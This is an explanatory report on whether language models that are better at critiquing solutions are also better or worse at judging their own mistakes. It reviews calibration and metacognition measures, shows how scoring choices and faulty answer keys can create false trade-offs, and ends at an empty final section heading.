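# Do language models that are better at finding errors know less about their own mistakes?

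## What would it mean for a good critic to be blind to its own mistakes?

Large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict the next word and then tuned to answer questions and follow instructions, are increasingly used to check answers, proofs and code as well as write them. One model, the solver, produces a solution, and a second model (or the same one in a fresh conversation) judges whether it contains an error. This report calls the judging model the critic, though many papers say "verifier" or "judge". People who rely on a critic need its verdicts to be right, and they also need some way to tell which verdicts to doubt. A critic can help with the second need if it can assess its own judgements, an ability psychologists call metacognition. It is an open question whether language models that are better at finding errors are also better at signalling their own, or worse.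 Few studies measure both abilities in the same models on the same task, so interpreting the evidence depends heavily on exactly what each study measured.

Suppose two critics review the same 100 solutions to mathematics problems, 50 of them flawed. The first critic catches 45 of the flawed solutions and passes the other five as sound, with 95% confidence in each of those five verdicts. The second catches only 30 and passes the other 20, with 60% confidence in each. The first critic misses fewer flaws, but it is more confident in its verdict when it misses one.

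It's tempting to pick the weaker one. It made more mistakes but at least it hedged, while the stronger critic was nearly certain about every flaw it let through. The figures don't support that conclusion, though, or the opposite one. They cover only verdicts that turned out wrong, and for a wrong verdict any confidence at all is too high. A critic that is exactly as reliable as it claims, right 95 times in 100 when it states 95%, will still be wrong five times, and it will have stated 95% each time. To compare the two critics one also needs their confidence in the verdicts they got right, and their verdicts on the 50 sound solutions. Here are four ways of filling in the missing figures, all consistent with the story so far:

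| Critic | Sound solutions it flags as flawed | Confidence in verdicts other than the missed flaws | Right verdicts out of 100 | Average confidence | Average confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 45 flaws | 0 | 95% | 95 | 95% | 0 points |
| Finds 45 flaws | 40 | 95% | 55 | 95% | +40 points |
| Finds 30 flaws | 0 | 60% | 80 | 60% | −20 points |
| Finds 30 flaws | 0 | 95% | 80 | 88% | +8 points |

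So the critic that was 95% sure of its misses might have stated the right confidence on average, or it might be very overconfident. The critic that hedged might be overconfident or very underconfident.

### Skill, calibration and sensitivity

On flawed work a critic's verdict is either a hit, which reports the error, or a miss, which passes the work as sound. On sound work the possible mistake is a false alarm, a report of an error that isn't there. (Papers that count acceptance as the positive verdict call the rate of misses the "false positive rate", which is the reverse of what a reader used to medical tests would expect.)

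Hits alone are a poor measure of skill, since a critic that flags everything finds all 50 flaws. Critique skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a critic separates flawed from sound work, regardless of its general tendency to accept or reject. The critic in the table's second row flags 90% of the flawed solutions but also 80% of the sound ones, so it barely separates them. A critic with 30 hits and five false alarms flags 60% of the flawed solutions and 10% of the sound ones, so it has much more skill despite finding fewer flaws.

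Self-knowledge covers several different things. Calibration is how closely a critic's stated confidence matches the share of its judgements that are right. If a critic is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence, shown in the last column of the table, is a cruder measure, equal to average confidence minus the share of judgements that are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence in 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points. But this varied with difficulty, and the models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension.

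Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in a single critic's average. Suppose the critic that finds 30 flaws raises no false alarms, and states 85% confidence in each of its 80 right verdicts and 60% in each of its 20 misses. Its average confidence is 80%, which equals the share of its verdicts that are right, so its overconfidence is zero. Its calibration is still poor, because every verdict at 60% is wrong and every verdict at 85% is right.

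That critic does have valuable confidence sensitivity, meaning that its confidence separates its right judgements from its wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme case, a participant who assigns 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. The participant's sensitivity is perfect, since anyone who notices the pattern can pick out each error, but its calibration is very poor. Conversely, a critic that is right on 80 verdicts in 100 and states 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, so its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

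Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor sensitivity. According to Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, engineers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling a model's confidence figures, whereas improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the model's design or training. They measure sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right judgement carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is worthless and 100% is perfect. In their mathematical model of a person taking advice from an AI system, a less accurate adviser with higher sensitivity can lead to better final decisions than a more accurate adviser with lower sensitivity, which matters for anyone choosing a critic. The result held in an experiment in which people judged which colour of dot was most numerous with an AI adviser's help.

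A critic's confidence in a solution is also different from its confidence in its verdict. A critic that gives a solution a 5% chance of being correct has low confidence in the solution but high confidence in its verdict that the solution is wrong. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, models saw ready-made answers, about half of them false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident, which on this task means they believed too many of the answers. It doesn't necessarily mean they were too sure of their own accept-or-reject verdicts.

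### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a critic's confidence is to ask the critic to state it. The critic gives its verdict, then writes a percentage or picks a phrase from a scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

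Researchers can also read confidence from token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. Both methods require access to the token probabilities.

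Repeated sampling doesn't require such access or a stated number. For example, if the researcher runs the critic on the same solution ten times and nine runs judge it sound, the critic's confidence that the solution is sound is 90%.

These methods can disagree. A critic could write "95%" next to a verdict that it reaches in only six runs out of ten. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True), percentages and phrases on a large multiple-choice exam, asking six openly downloadable models about each answer option in turn. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points with P(True), 41 with written percentages and 45 with phrases. For a small Gemma 3 model, the gap was smallest with phrases, at 55 points, followed by P(True) at 65 and percentages at 71. A finding that a critic is overconfident therefore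 applies to the model and the method together, and a ranking of critics by self-knowledge means little unless they were all tested with the same method.

### Three versions of the claim

"Better critics know less about their own mistakes" could mean at least three things, and they need different experiments.

The blindness could lie in the critic's confidence in its verdicts, as with the two critics above. A strong critic would then be too confident when it passes flawed work, and its confidence would be a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. It doesn't matter who wrote the work. Testing this requires verdicts on both flawed and sound work, with a confidence figure for each verdict.

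Blindness could instead mean that a critic fails to notice that an answer it produced earlier is wrong. The relevant measure is the own-error effect, the extra chance that a critic accepts a wrong answer *because* it produced that answer itself. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in step-by-step reasoning about audio recordings, compared each critic's score on its own reasoning with its score on other models' reasoning. Only two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own, and some of the strongest critics overall did substantially worse. This suggests an own-error effect but doesn't establish one, because a model's own errors may be of a kind it finds hard to detect whoever makes them. The comparison also didn't include the critics' confidence, so it can't show whether they were overconfident.

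Alternatively, the claim could be about how well a critic estimates its overall success. Before starting on the 100 solutions, the critic predicts how many it will judge correctly, or afterwards it estimates how many it got right. It could get the total exactly right without knowing which of its verdicts were wrong.

In principle, one model could be well calibrated on other models' work, very bad at spotting its own errors, and accurate about its total score. So evidence for one version of the claim doesn't by itself support the others.

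### Trade off, rise together, or vary separately

Each version has three possible answers. Critique skill and self-knowledge might trade off, so that models with higher d′ tend to have, for example, worse calibration or a larger own-error effect. They might rise together. Or they might vary separately, in which case models' ranking by skill is a poor guide to their ranking by self-knowledge, and training could improve one without changing the other. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability changes or differs without a matching change or difference in the other.

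Studies of people point in different directions. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills needed to produce a right answer are often the same ones needed to recognise it, so people who lack them make mistakes and also fail to notice. In their tests of humour, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Students also graded classmates' grammar tests, which is about the closest the studies came to testing critique. Grades given by top-quarter students tracked the true scores much better than those given by bottom-quarter students (average correlations of .66 and .37). After a short course in logic, low scorers correctly marked their own earlier answers on 9.3 problems out of 10, compared with 3.5 for low scorers who hadn't taken the course. This training result is the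 most persuasive evidence, because noise in self-estimates is enough to make low scorers look overconfident but wouldn't produce a jump after training. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less prone to bias than others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports their finding that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had larger blind spots and were generally no less biased on the actual tasks. Its own experiments, with 1,057 participants, cast some doubt on how far the blind spot is a failure of self-knowledge.

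Studies of language models have found more than one pattern. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found the Kruger and Dunning pattern, in which weaker models overestimated their performance while stronger ones judged theirs more accurately or even underestimated it. This favours the view that skill and self-knowledge rise together, although the models were answering questions rather than criticising work.

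Servajean and Servajean measured skill and confidence on the same judgements, and in their results a model's skill and its ability to judge its own answers seem to vary separately. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks and asked for a confidence rating after each judgement. They compared the models on metacognitive efficiency, roughly the share of the information available for the judgement that is reflected in the confidence ratings, because a model with little skill has little information to base its confidence on. In the task most like critique, which was to detect whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's skill (d′) was more than twice that of either of the other models, but its lead in efficiency was too small to be conclusive. In telling spoken from written sentences, DeepSeek had the highest d′ and the lowest efficiency, which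 on its own would look like a trade-off, although the efficiency gap between DeepSeek and Mistral was also too small to be conclusive. In judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, the three models had about the same d′, but DeepSeek's efficiency was clearly lower than that of the other two. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, but these results do show that the relationship between skill and efficiency can change with the task.

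The philosophical paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a language model can contain information about its own errors, and sometimes even use it, without that information being available to the model's self-assessment. If so, a critic's stated confidence may not reflect information that its verdicts already depend on, and training that improves its verdicts won't necessarily make its confidence more accurate.

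## Can the scoring create a false trade-off?

Scoring can create a false trade-off between skill and self-knowledge, and it can also make the two seem to rise together when they don't. Most measures of confidence change when a critic simply gets better at separating flawed work from sound work, but not all in the same direction. Mistakes in the answer key add further distortions, which tend to be largest for the strongest models. These problems mostly affect the first version of the claim, which is about a critic's confidence in its verdicts.

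To see how this happens, it helps to have the formula for critique skill. If H is the share of flawed solutions that a critic flags and F is the share of sound solutions that it flags, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Of the two critics compared earlier, the one that flags 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and the one that flags 90% and 80% has only 0.44. (A critic with no false alarms would have an infinite d′, so researchers often add half a case to each count.)

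The formula comes from signal detection theory, a model of decisions under noise that psychologists developed to study perception. In this model, the critic combines everything it detects about a solution into one number, the strength of the evidence that the solution is flawed. This number follows one bell curve for sound solutions and another of equal width for flawed ones. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations.

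### An ideal critic grows more confident in its mistakes

Suppose that half the solutions are flawed and that the critic uses its evidence as well as anyone could. Its evidence x centres on +d′/2 for flawed solutions and −d′/2 for sound ones, with a standard deviation of 1. It flags a solution whenever x is above zero, and its confidence c is the exact probability that the verdict is right:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d'|x|}}$$

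Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, uses the same construction as a yardstick for people's confidence ratings. This critic is perfectly calibrated by design. Here is how it does at three levels of skill:

| d′ | Verdicts that are right | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 71.2% | 64.5% | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 84% | 86.6% | 70.8% | 15.8 points |
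| 3 | 93% | 94.7% | 73.8% | 20.9 points |

The set-up treats flawed and sound solutions alike, so the "when wrong" column also gives the critic's mean confidence on its misses. This confidence rises with skill even though the critic is perfectly calibrated at every skill level. As d′ grows, it approaches π/4, or about 78.5%.

This happens because the same x gives a higher confidence when d′ is larger. The higher confidence is justified, because strong critics are rarely misled, but it also applies in the few cases where the evidence points the wrong way. The rise levels off because a very strong critic's mistakes come almost entirely from cases close to the dividing line, where confidence is lowest.

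The better critics are more confident when they miss a flaw, but their confidence in right verdicts rises faster, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong verdicts triples. Someone who compared these critics only on the flaws they missed might well conclude that skill and self-knowledge trade off, even though no critic could use its evidence better than these do.

The size of the effect depends on the bell curves, and other kinds of evidence can remove it or make it much larger. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares three perfectly calibrated classifiers that are each right 70% of the time. One has bell-shaped evidence like the critic above, one always states 70% confidence, and one either knows the answer for certain or guesses at 50%. A critic of the third kind makes mistakes only when it guesses, so its confidence on mistakes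 is 50% however skilled it is. If a critic always states its own accuracy, its confidence on mistakes equals its accuracy, and so rises with it. All other calibrated critics fall between these two. At 93% accuracy, a calibrated critic's mean confidence on its mistakes could be anything from 50% to 93%, so a figure in that range doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

The proportion of flawed solutions also affects the critic's confidence when it misses a flaw. If only one solution in ten is flawed, and the critic with a d′ of 2 knows this and allows for it, it will miss 54% of the flaws, and its mean confidence on those misses will be 79% instead of 71%. Its skill and calibration haven't changed. Two studies that use different proportions of flawed work can therefore report different levels of confidence on misses for the same critic.

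### Calibration scores can improve with accuracy alone

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of calibration. The researcher sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence (often ten, each ten points wide) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its verdicts that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

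Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. ECE measures calibration only, not confidence sensitivity.

A critic that reports 90% confidence in every verdict has an ECE of 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 90%, its ECE falls to 0, even though its confidence contains no information about any particular verdict before or after training. Across a group of such critics with accuracies between 60% and 90%, calibration would improve steadily with accuracy. If they all reported 60% confidence instead, calibration would worsen just as steadily as accuracy rose.

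Real models come close to this. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. With so few numbers in regular use, most of the bins in the ECE formula are empty or nearly so, and ECE largely reflects the gap between each model's most common number and its accuracy. The most accurate of the six, GPT-5.2, had the lowest ECE (0.08), and the least accurate, Qwen3-30B, had the highest (0.17). That could mean that the stronger model is better at judging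 its own answers, but it could also be partly an effect like that of the critic that always says 90%.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

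In this formula, k runs over the distinct confidence levels, a_k is the share right at level k, and a is the share right overall. The first part is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, so it measures how well the confidence figures separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The last part depends only on overall accuracy, falling from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%.

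The total Brier score can be misleading. For the critic that always says 90%, it improves from 0.33 to 0.09 as accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, even though resolution stays at zero. The ideal critic's score also improves, from 0.199 to 0.112 to 0.049, but its resolution rises from 0.014 to 0.021 and then falls to 0.013. Resolution falls at the end because 93% of verdicts are right, which leaves little variation in accuracy for confidence to track. Resolution can therefore suggest a trade-off among strong critics that wouldn't appear among weaker ones.

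### Measures of confidence sensitivity

Li and Steyvers's measure of confidence sensitivity is the standard one, the area under the confidence ROC curve, usually written AUROC₂. With ties counting half, its formula is

$$\text{AUROC}_2 = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

To draw the curve, you slide a cut-off down the confidence scale and plot the share of right verdicts above it against the share of wrong verdicts above it. The critic that always says 90% scores 50%, as it should. Adding ten points to every confidence rating doesn't change the score, as long as no rating hits the top of the scale. This solves the problem with ECE, but the score still depends on the critic's skill at the task. The ideal critic's AUROC₂ is 66% at a d′ of 1, 80% at 2 and 90% at 3, because a more skilled critic has more information to base its confidence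 on. A model with a higher AUROC₂ than another may therefore just be better at the task.

For this reason Servajean and Servajean prefer meta-d′, which psychologists have used for years. Roughly, it is the d′ that an ideal critic would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a real critic gave. The researcher counts how often each confidence level c came with each verdict r on each type of solution s (flawed or sound), and finds the skill level D that makes those counts most likely:

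$$\text{meta-}d' = \arg\max_{D} \sum_{r,s,c} n_{rsc}\,\log P_D(c \mid r, s), \qquad M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

The fit also adjusts the cut-offs between confidence levels, so a critic that habitually gives high ratings shouldn't gain or lose by it. Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get M, the metacognitive efficiency introduced earlier. An ideal critic has an M of 1 at every skill level. A critic with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2 has an M of 0.6, and its confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal critic with a d′ of 1.2.

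This is probably the best available answer to the skill problem for accept-or-reject verdicts, but it requires a decision between two options, with a d′ of its own, followed by a confidence rating. A model that writes a free-form answer doesn't make such a decision, and neither does a critic that has to name the first wrong step in a proof. The usual workaround for open-ended questions treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options and calculates d′ from the confidence ratings themselves. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that both halves of the ratio then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps M near 1 however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When Cacioli calculated M this way for several models, their ranking by M closely matched their ranking by the relative widths of the two bell curves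 (a rank correlation of 0.95).

The objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang's second finding, that every model they tested had a higher M on a 0–20 confidence scale than on the usual 0–100 one. M rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. None of their tests involves a choice between two fixed options, and they calculate d′ from the confidence ratings. Their evidence that the ratings cluster on a few round numbers doesn't depend on that calculation, but it's less clear what the differences in M mean.

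M is also undefined when d′ is zero and unstable when d′ is small, because it divides by d′. Neither M nor AUROC₂ can be computed for a critic that makes no mistakes, because there are no wrong verdicts to compare with the right ones.

### How much the measures drift in practice

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people. To see how much task performance affected the measures, Rahnev used three sets of experiments, with 20, 466 and 484 participants, in which people made a two-way choice about an image and rated their confidence. Each set included easier and harder images. There's little reason to think people know their own minds less well when an image is fainter, so a good measure should give about the same result for easy and hard images.

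AUROC₂ and meta-d′ failed this test badly. They were 2.3 and 2.5 standard deviations higher on the easiest images than on the hardest, which are very large effects for psychology. M did much better, and was 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easiest images. That difference is small, but the four other ratio measures also fell on easier images in all three data sets. The correction therefore seems to go slightly too far, enough to produce a weak trade-off between skill and self-knowledge where there isn't one.

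Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ did worse than dividing meta-d′ by d′, with a fall of 0.58 standard deviations. This could happen, for example, if a critic always loses a fifth of its evidence before rating its confidence, so that M is 0.8 at every skill level. Meta-d′ minus d′ would then be −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 at a d′ of 1, 2 and 3. The critic's self-knowledge would seem to decline as its skill improves, even though it always loses the same share of evidence.

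Rahnev's data come from people looking at images, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models. The data also compare the same person on easy and hard images, rather than a strong critic with a weak one. But the theory also predicts the large rise in AUROC₂, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to language models. Two of Rahnev's warnings apply directly to tests of critique. M becomes unreliable when d′ is below about 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy, and many critics do no better than that on subtle errors. Mixing easy and hard items also inflates M, and most collections of flawed solutions contain both glaring and subtle errors.

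### Measuring confidence as information

For tasks without a two-way decision, Dayan proposes measuring how much a confidence rating reduces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an answer is right with probability p, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0 or 100%. Metacognitive information is the uncertainty before seeing the confidence rating minus the average uncertainty after seeing it. The normalised version divides this by the starting uncertainty:

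$$\text{meta-}I = h(a) - \sum_c P(c)\,h(a_c), \qquad \text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{\text{meta-}I}{h(a)}$$

One participant in Dayan's example was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty per trial about whether the answer was right. The participant was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials. Knowing the confidence level reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, or about 16%.

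The measure doesn't assume normal distributions, and it works equally well for verdicts, multiple-choice questions and free-form answers. It doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't depend on whether confidence rises or falls with correctness, so a critic that was always less confident when right would score as well as one that was always more confident when right.

The amount of information in the critic's confidence also depends on skill. The ideal critic's confidence provides 0.052 bits at a d′ of 1, 0.117 at 2 and 0.114 at 3, rising and then falling for the same reason that resolution does. Dividing these values by the starting uncertainty overcorrects for the fall, so the normalised figure climbs from 6% to 19% to 32%.

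Meyen and colleagues propose a different correction. For a calibrated two-way classifier with a given accuracy, they derive the least information its confidence could add (none, if confidence never varies) and the most (if it always either knows or guesses). Their "relative metainformation" is the position within that range:

$$\text{RMI} = \frac{\text{meta-}I}{h(a) - 2(1-a)}$$

This at least guarantees that 0 and 1 mean the same thing for weak and strong critics. The ideal critic's score still rises as it improves, from 0.19 to 0.37 to 0.52. Dayan also suggests dividing by the information that the ideal critic would provide at the same d′. This keeps the ideal critic's score at 1 by definition, but it again assumes bell curves and requires a two-way decision.

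### A wrong answer key hurts the best models most

All these measures assume that the researcher knows which verdicts are right. Suppose that the answer key for a test with two possible labels is wrong on a random 5% of items. If a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 items correctly, the key marks 475 of those correct answers as mistakes, along with 475 of the 500 wrong ones. So half of the model's apparent mistakes are correct answers. For a model that is right on 70% of items, the same calculation gives 350 correct answers among 3,200 apparent mistakes, or 11%.

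In any study of confidence in mistakes, half of the strong model's apparent mistakes are then correct answers, about which it is naturally confident. For the ideal critics above, a key with 5% errors would raise the mean confidence on apparent mistakes from 64.5% to 65.2% at a d′ of 1, but from 73.8% to 82.7% at a d′ of 3, nearly doubling the difference between the two critics. The faulty key also lowers AUROC₂. If two models have accuracies of 95% and 70% and both have a true AUROC₂ of 80%, the measured values would be 65% for the more accurate model and 76% for the other, which makes equal self-knowledge look like a trade-off.

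The answer key in a critique test might label a sound solution as flawed. If a critic correctly accepts that solution with 98% confidence, it is scored as having missed a flaw with 98% confidence. Such cases make a strong critic seem unaware of its own mistakes.

An error rate of 5% is lower than auditors have found in some tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck the scoring of six physics benchmarks. For three of them, which draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists looked at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They traced 148 of the 152 cases to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and the other four to the model. In one case, a rule-based grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

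The audit deliberately looked at questions a strong model seemed to get wrong, where faults in the answer key are more common, so the 97% doesn't apply to the whole key. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the corrections, but the audit kept only 116 of the 202 questions, so some of the rise may come from the choice of questions. The study tested solvers and didn't measure confidence, but anyone who had used the original scores to study how confident GPT-5.6-Sol is when it's wrong would have been studying mostly correct answers on those 152 questions.

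*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) did check both the models' confidence and whether their answers had been scored correctly. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and inspected every answer that the automatic scoring rejected. Some rejected answers differed from the key only in form ("James Hazell" instead of "Hazell"), and in another case the key was wrong about how many Grand Slam titles Jimmy Connors had won. After the researchers marked several answers as correct and dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries, DeepSeek's apparent mistakes fell from 14 to nine and Sonnet's from 12 to eight. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and apparent calibration improved substantially.

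The researchers didn't recheck the answers that the scoring had accepted, so the audit could only raise accuracy. It also left only eight or nine mistakes per model, too few to show much about either model's self-knowledge. Still, it shows that a third of a good model's apparent mistakes can come from the scoring. In a small example from the same paper, Sonnet 5 acted as a critic. It compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked those 20 and overturned 15. If another study had used Sonnet's verdicts as its answer key, most of the "errors" would have been false alarms.

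### A perfect trade-off that mostly disappeared

Cacioli's paper documents the clearest published case of scoring producing a trade-off. The study tested four small open models: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions with short answers. Each did this at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, giving 224,000 answers in total. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability per token of the answer. The results are therefore evidence about models' confidence in their own answers to factual questions, which is related to the first version of the claim but doesn't test critique.

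The first problem was that an earlier version of the paper used the measure M, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which doesn't work for open-ended questions. Cacioli replaced it with normalised metacognitive information, and reports that this reversed the comparison between models.

The second version then found a perfect trade-off on TriviaQA between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was (rank correlation −1.00). For an ideal two-way critic, confidence becomes more informative by this measure as skill increases, so the result looked like more than a side effect of accuracy.

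The second problem was the answer key, or more precisely the program that compared answers with it. The program accepted an answer if it matched the key exactly or was very similar as a string of characters. If the key had "Paris" and the model wrote a whole sentence containing "Paris", the program would often mark it wrong. Some models are much wordier than others, so the errors weren't random. When people checked 1,200 answers, it turned out that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli then changed the program to accept any answer that contained a correct name or phrase from the key, which raised its agreement with the human checkers from 76% to 86%. These are the results on TriviaQA before and after:

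| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Nearly all of the change comes from Mistral. It had seemed to be the least accurate model and to have the most informative confidence, but it now ranks third of four on both. The correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship.

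The faulty program made Mistral's confidence look more informative, whereas random labelling errors would have made it look less so. This is probably because length affected both the confidence measure and the scoring. If Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower average token probabilities, and the program tended to reject longer answers, then low confidence would seem to predict mistakes because both were related to length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that when the same factor biases both the confidence measure and the scoring, it systematically distorts rankings by AUROC. They also found this distortion in practice across four models, four data sets and seven ways of scoring answers. Scoring by a language model was the least affected by length.

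The −0.80 correlation that remains on TriviaQA is weak evidence of a trade-off. With only four models, one random ordering in six would give a correlation at least that negative, and the other data set, Natural Questions, shows no trade-off. The labels also still contain errors: a further human check found that 18% of the answers the corrected program rejects are correct, and that this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli describes Gemma-2 as reliably the least informative model on both data sets, but the paper's figures for Natural Questions put Mistral lower (0.085, against 0.108 for Gemma-2).

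Some other findings held up better. When Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose by 26 points for the base version of Llama and by 17 for Gemma-2. Part of that difference is because the base Llama had more room to improve. Ranking the four models by this gain gave the same order as ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of the four. This is a modest dissociation between skill and confidence sensitivity within a single model, so it avoids the problem of comparing models that write in different styles.

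### Which way skill pushes each measure

The table shows the ideal critic's results. This critic always makes the best possible use of its evidence, so any change from left to right is due to skill alone. The last column describes the false impression each measure could create when researchers compare weak and strong critics.

| Measure | What it isolates | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 | Effect of skill alone |
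|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on misses | Nothing by itself | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.738 | Rises, so strong critics look worse |
| Expected calibration error | Match between stated confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | None here; falls with accuracy for a critic stuck on a high number, so strong critics look better |
| Brier score | Accuracy, calibration and resolution combined | 0.199 | 0.112 | 0.049 | Falls, so strong critics look better |
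| Resolution (part of the Brier score) | Differences in accuracy between confidence levels | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.013 | Rises, then falls, so very strong critics look worse |
| AUROC₂ | Confidence sensitivity, without calibration | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Rises, so strong critics look better |
| meta-d′ | Confidence sensitivity in units of d′ | 1 | 2 | 3 | Rises, so strong critics look better |
| M (meta-d′ divided by d′) | Share of the critic's evidence that reaches its confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | None in theory; falls slightly in Rahnev's data, so strong critics look slightly worse |
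| meta-d′ minus d′ | Intended to isolate the same thing as M | 0 | 0 | 0 | None here; falls in Rahnev's data, so strong critics look worse |
| Metacognitive information (bits) | Uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.114 | Rises, then falls slightly |
| Normalised metacognitive information | The same, as a share of the starting uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 | Rises, so strong critics look better |
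| Relative metainformation | Position between the least and most information possible at that accuracy | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 | Rises, so strong critics look better |

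## Do more capable models know better when they are wrong?

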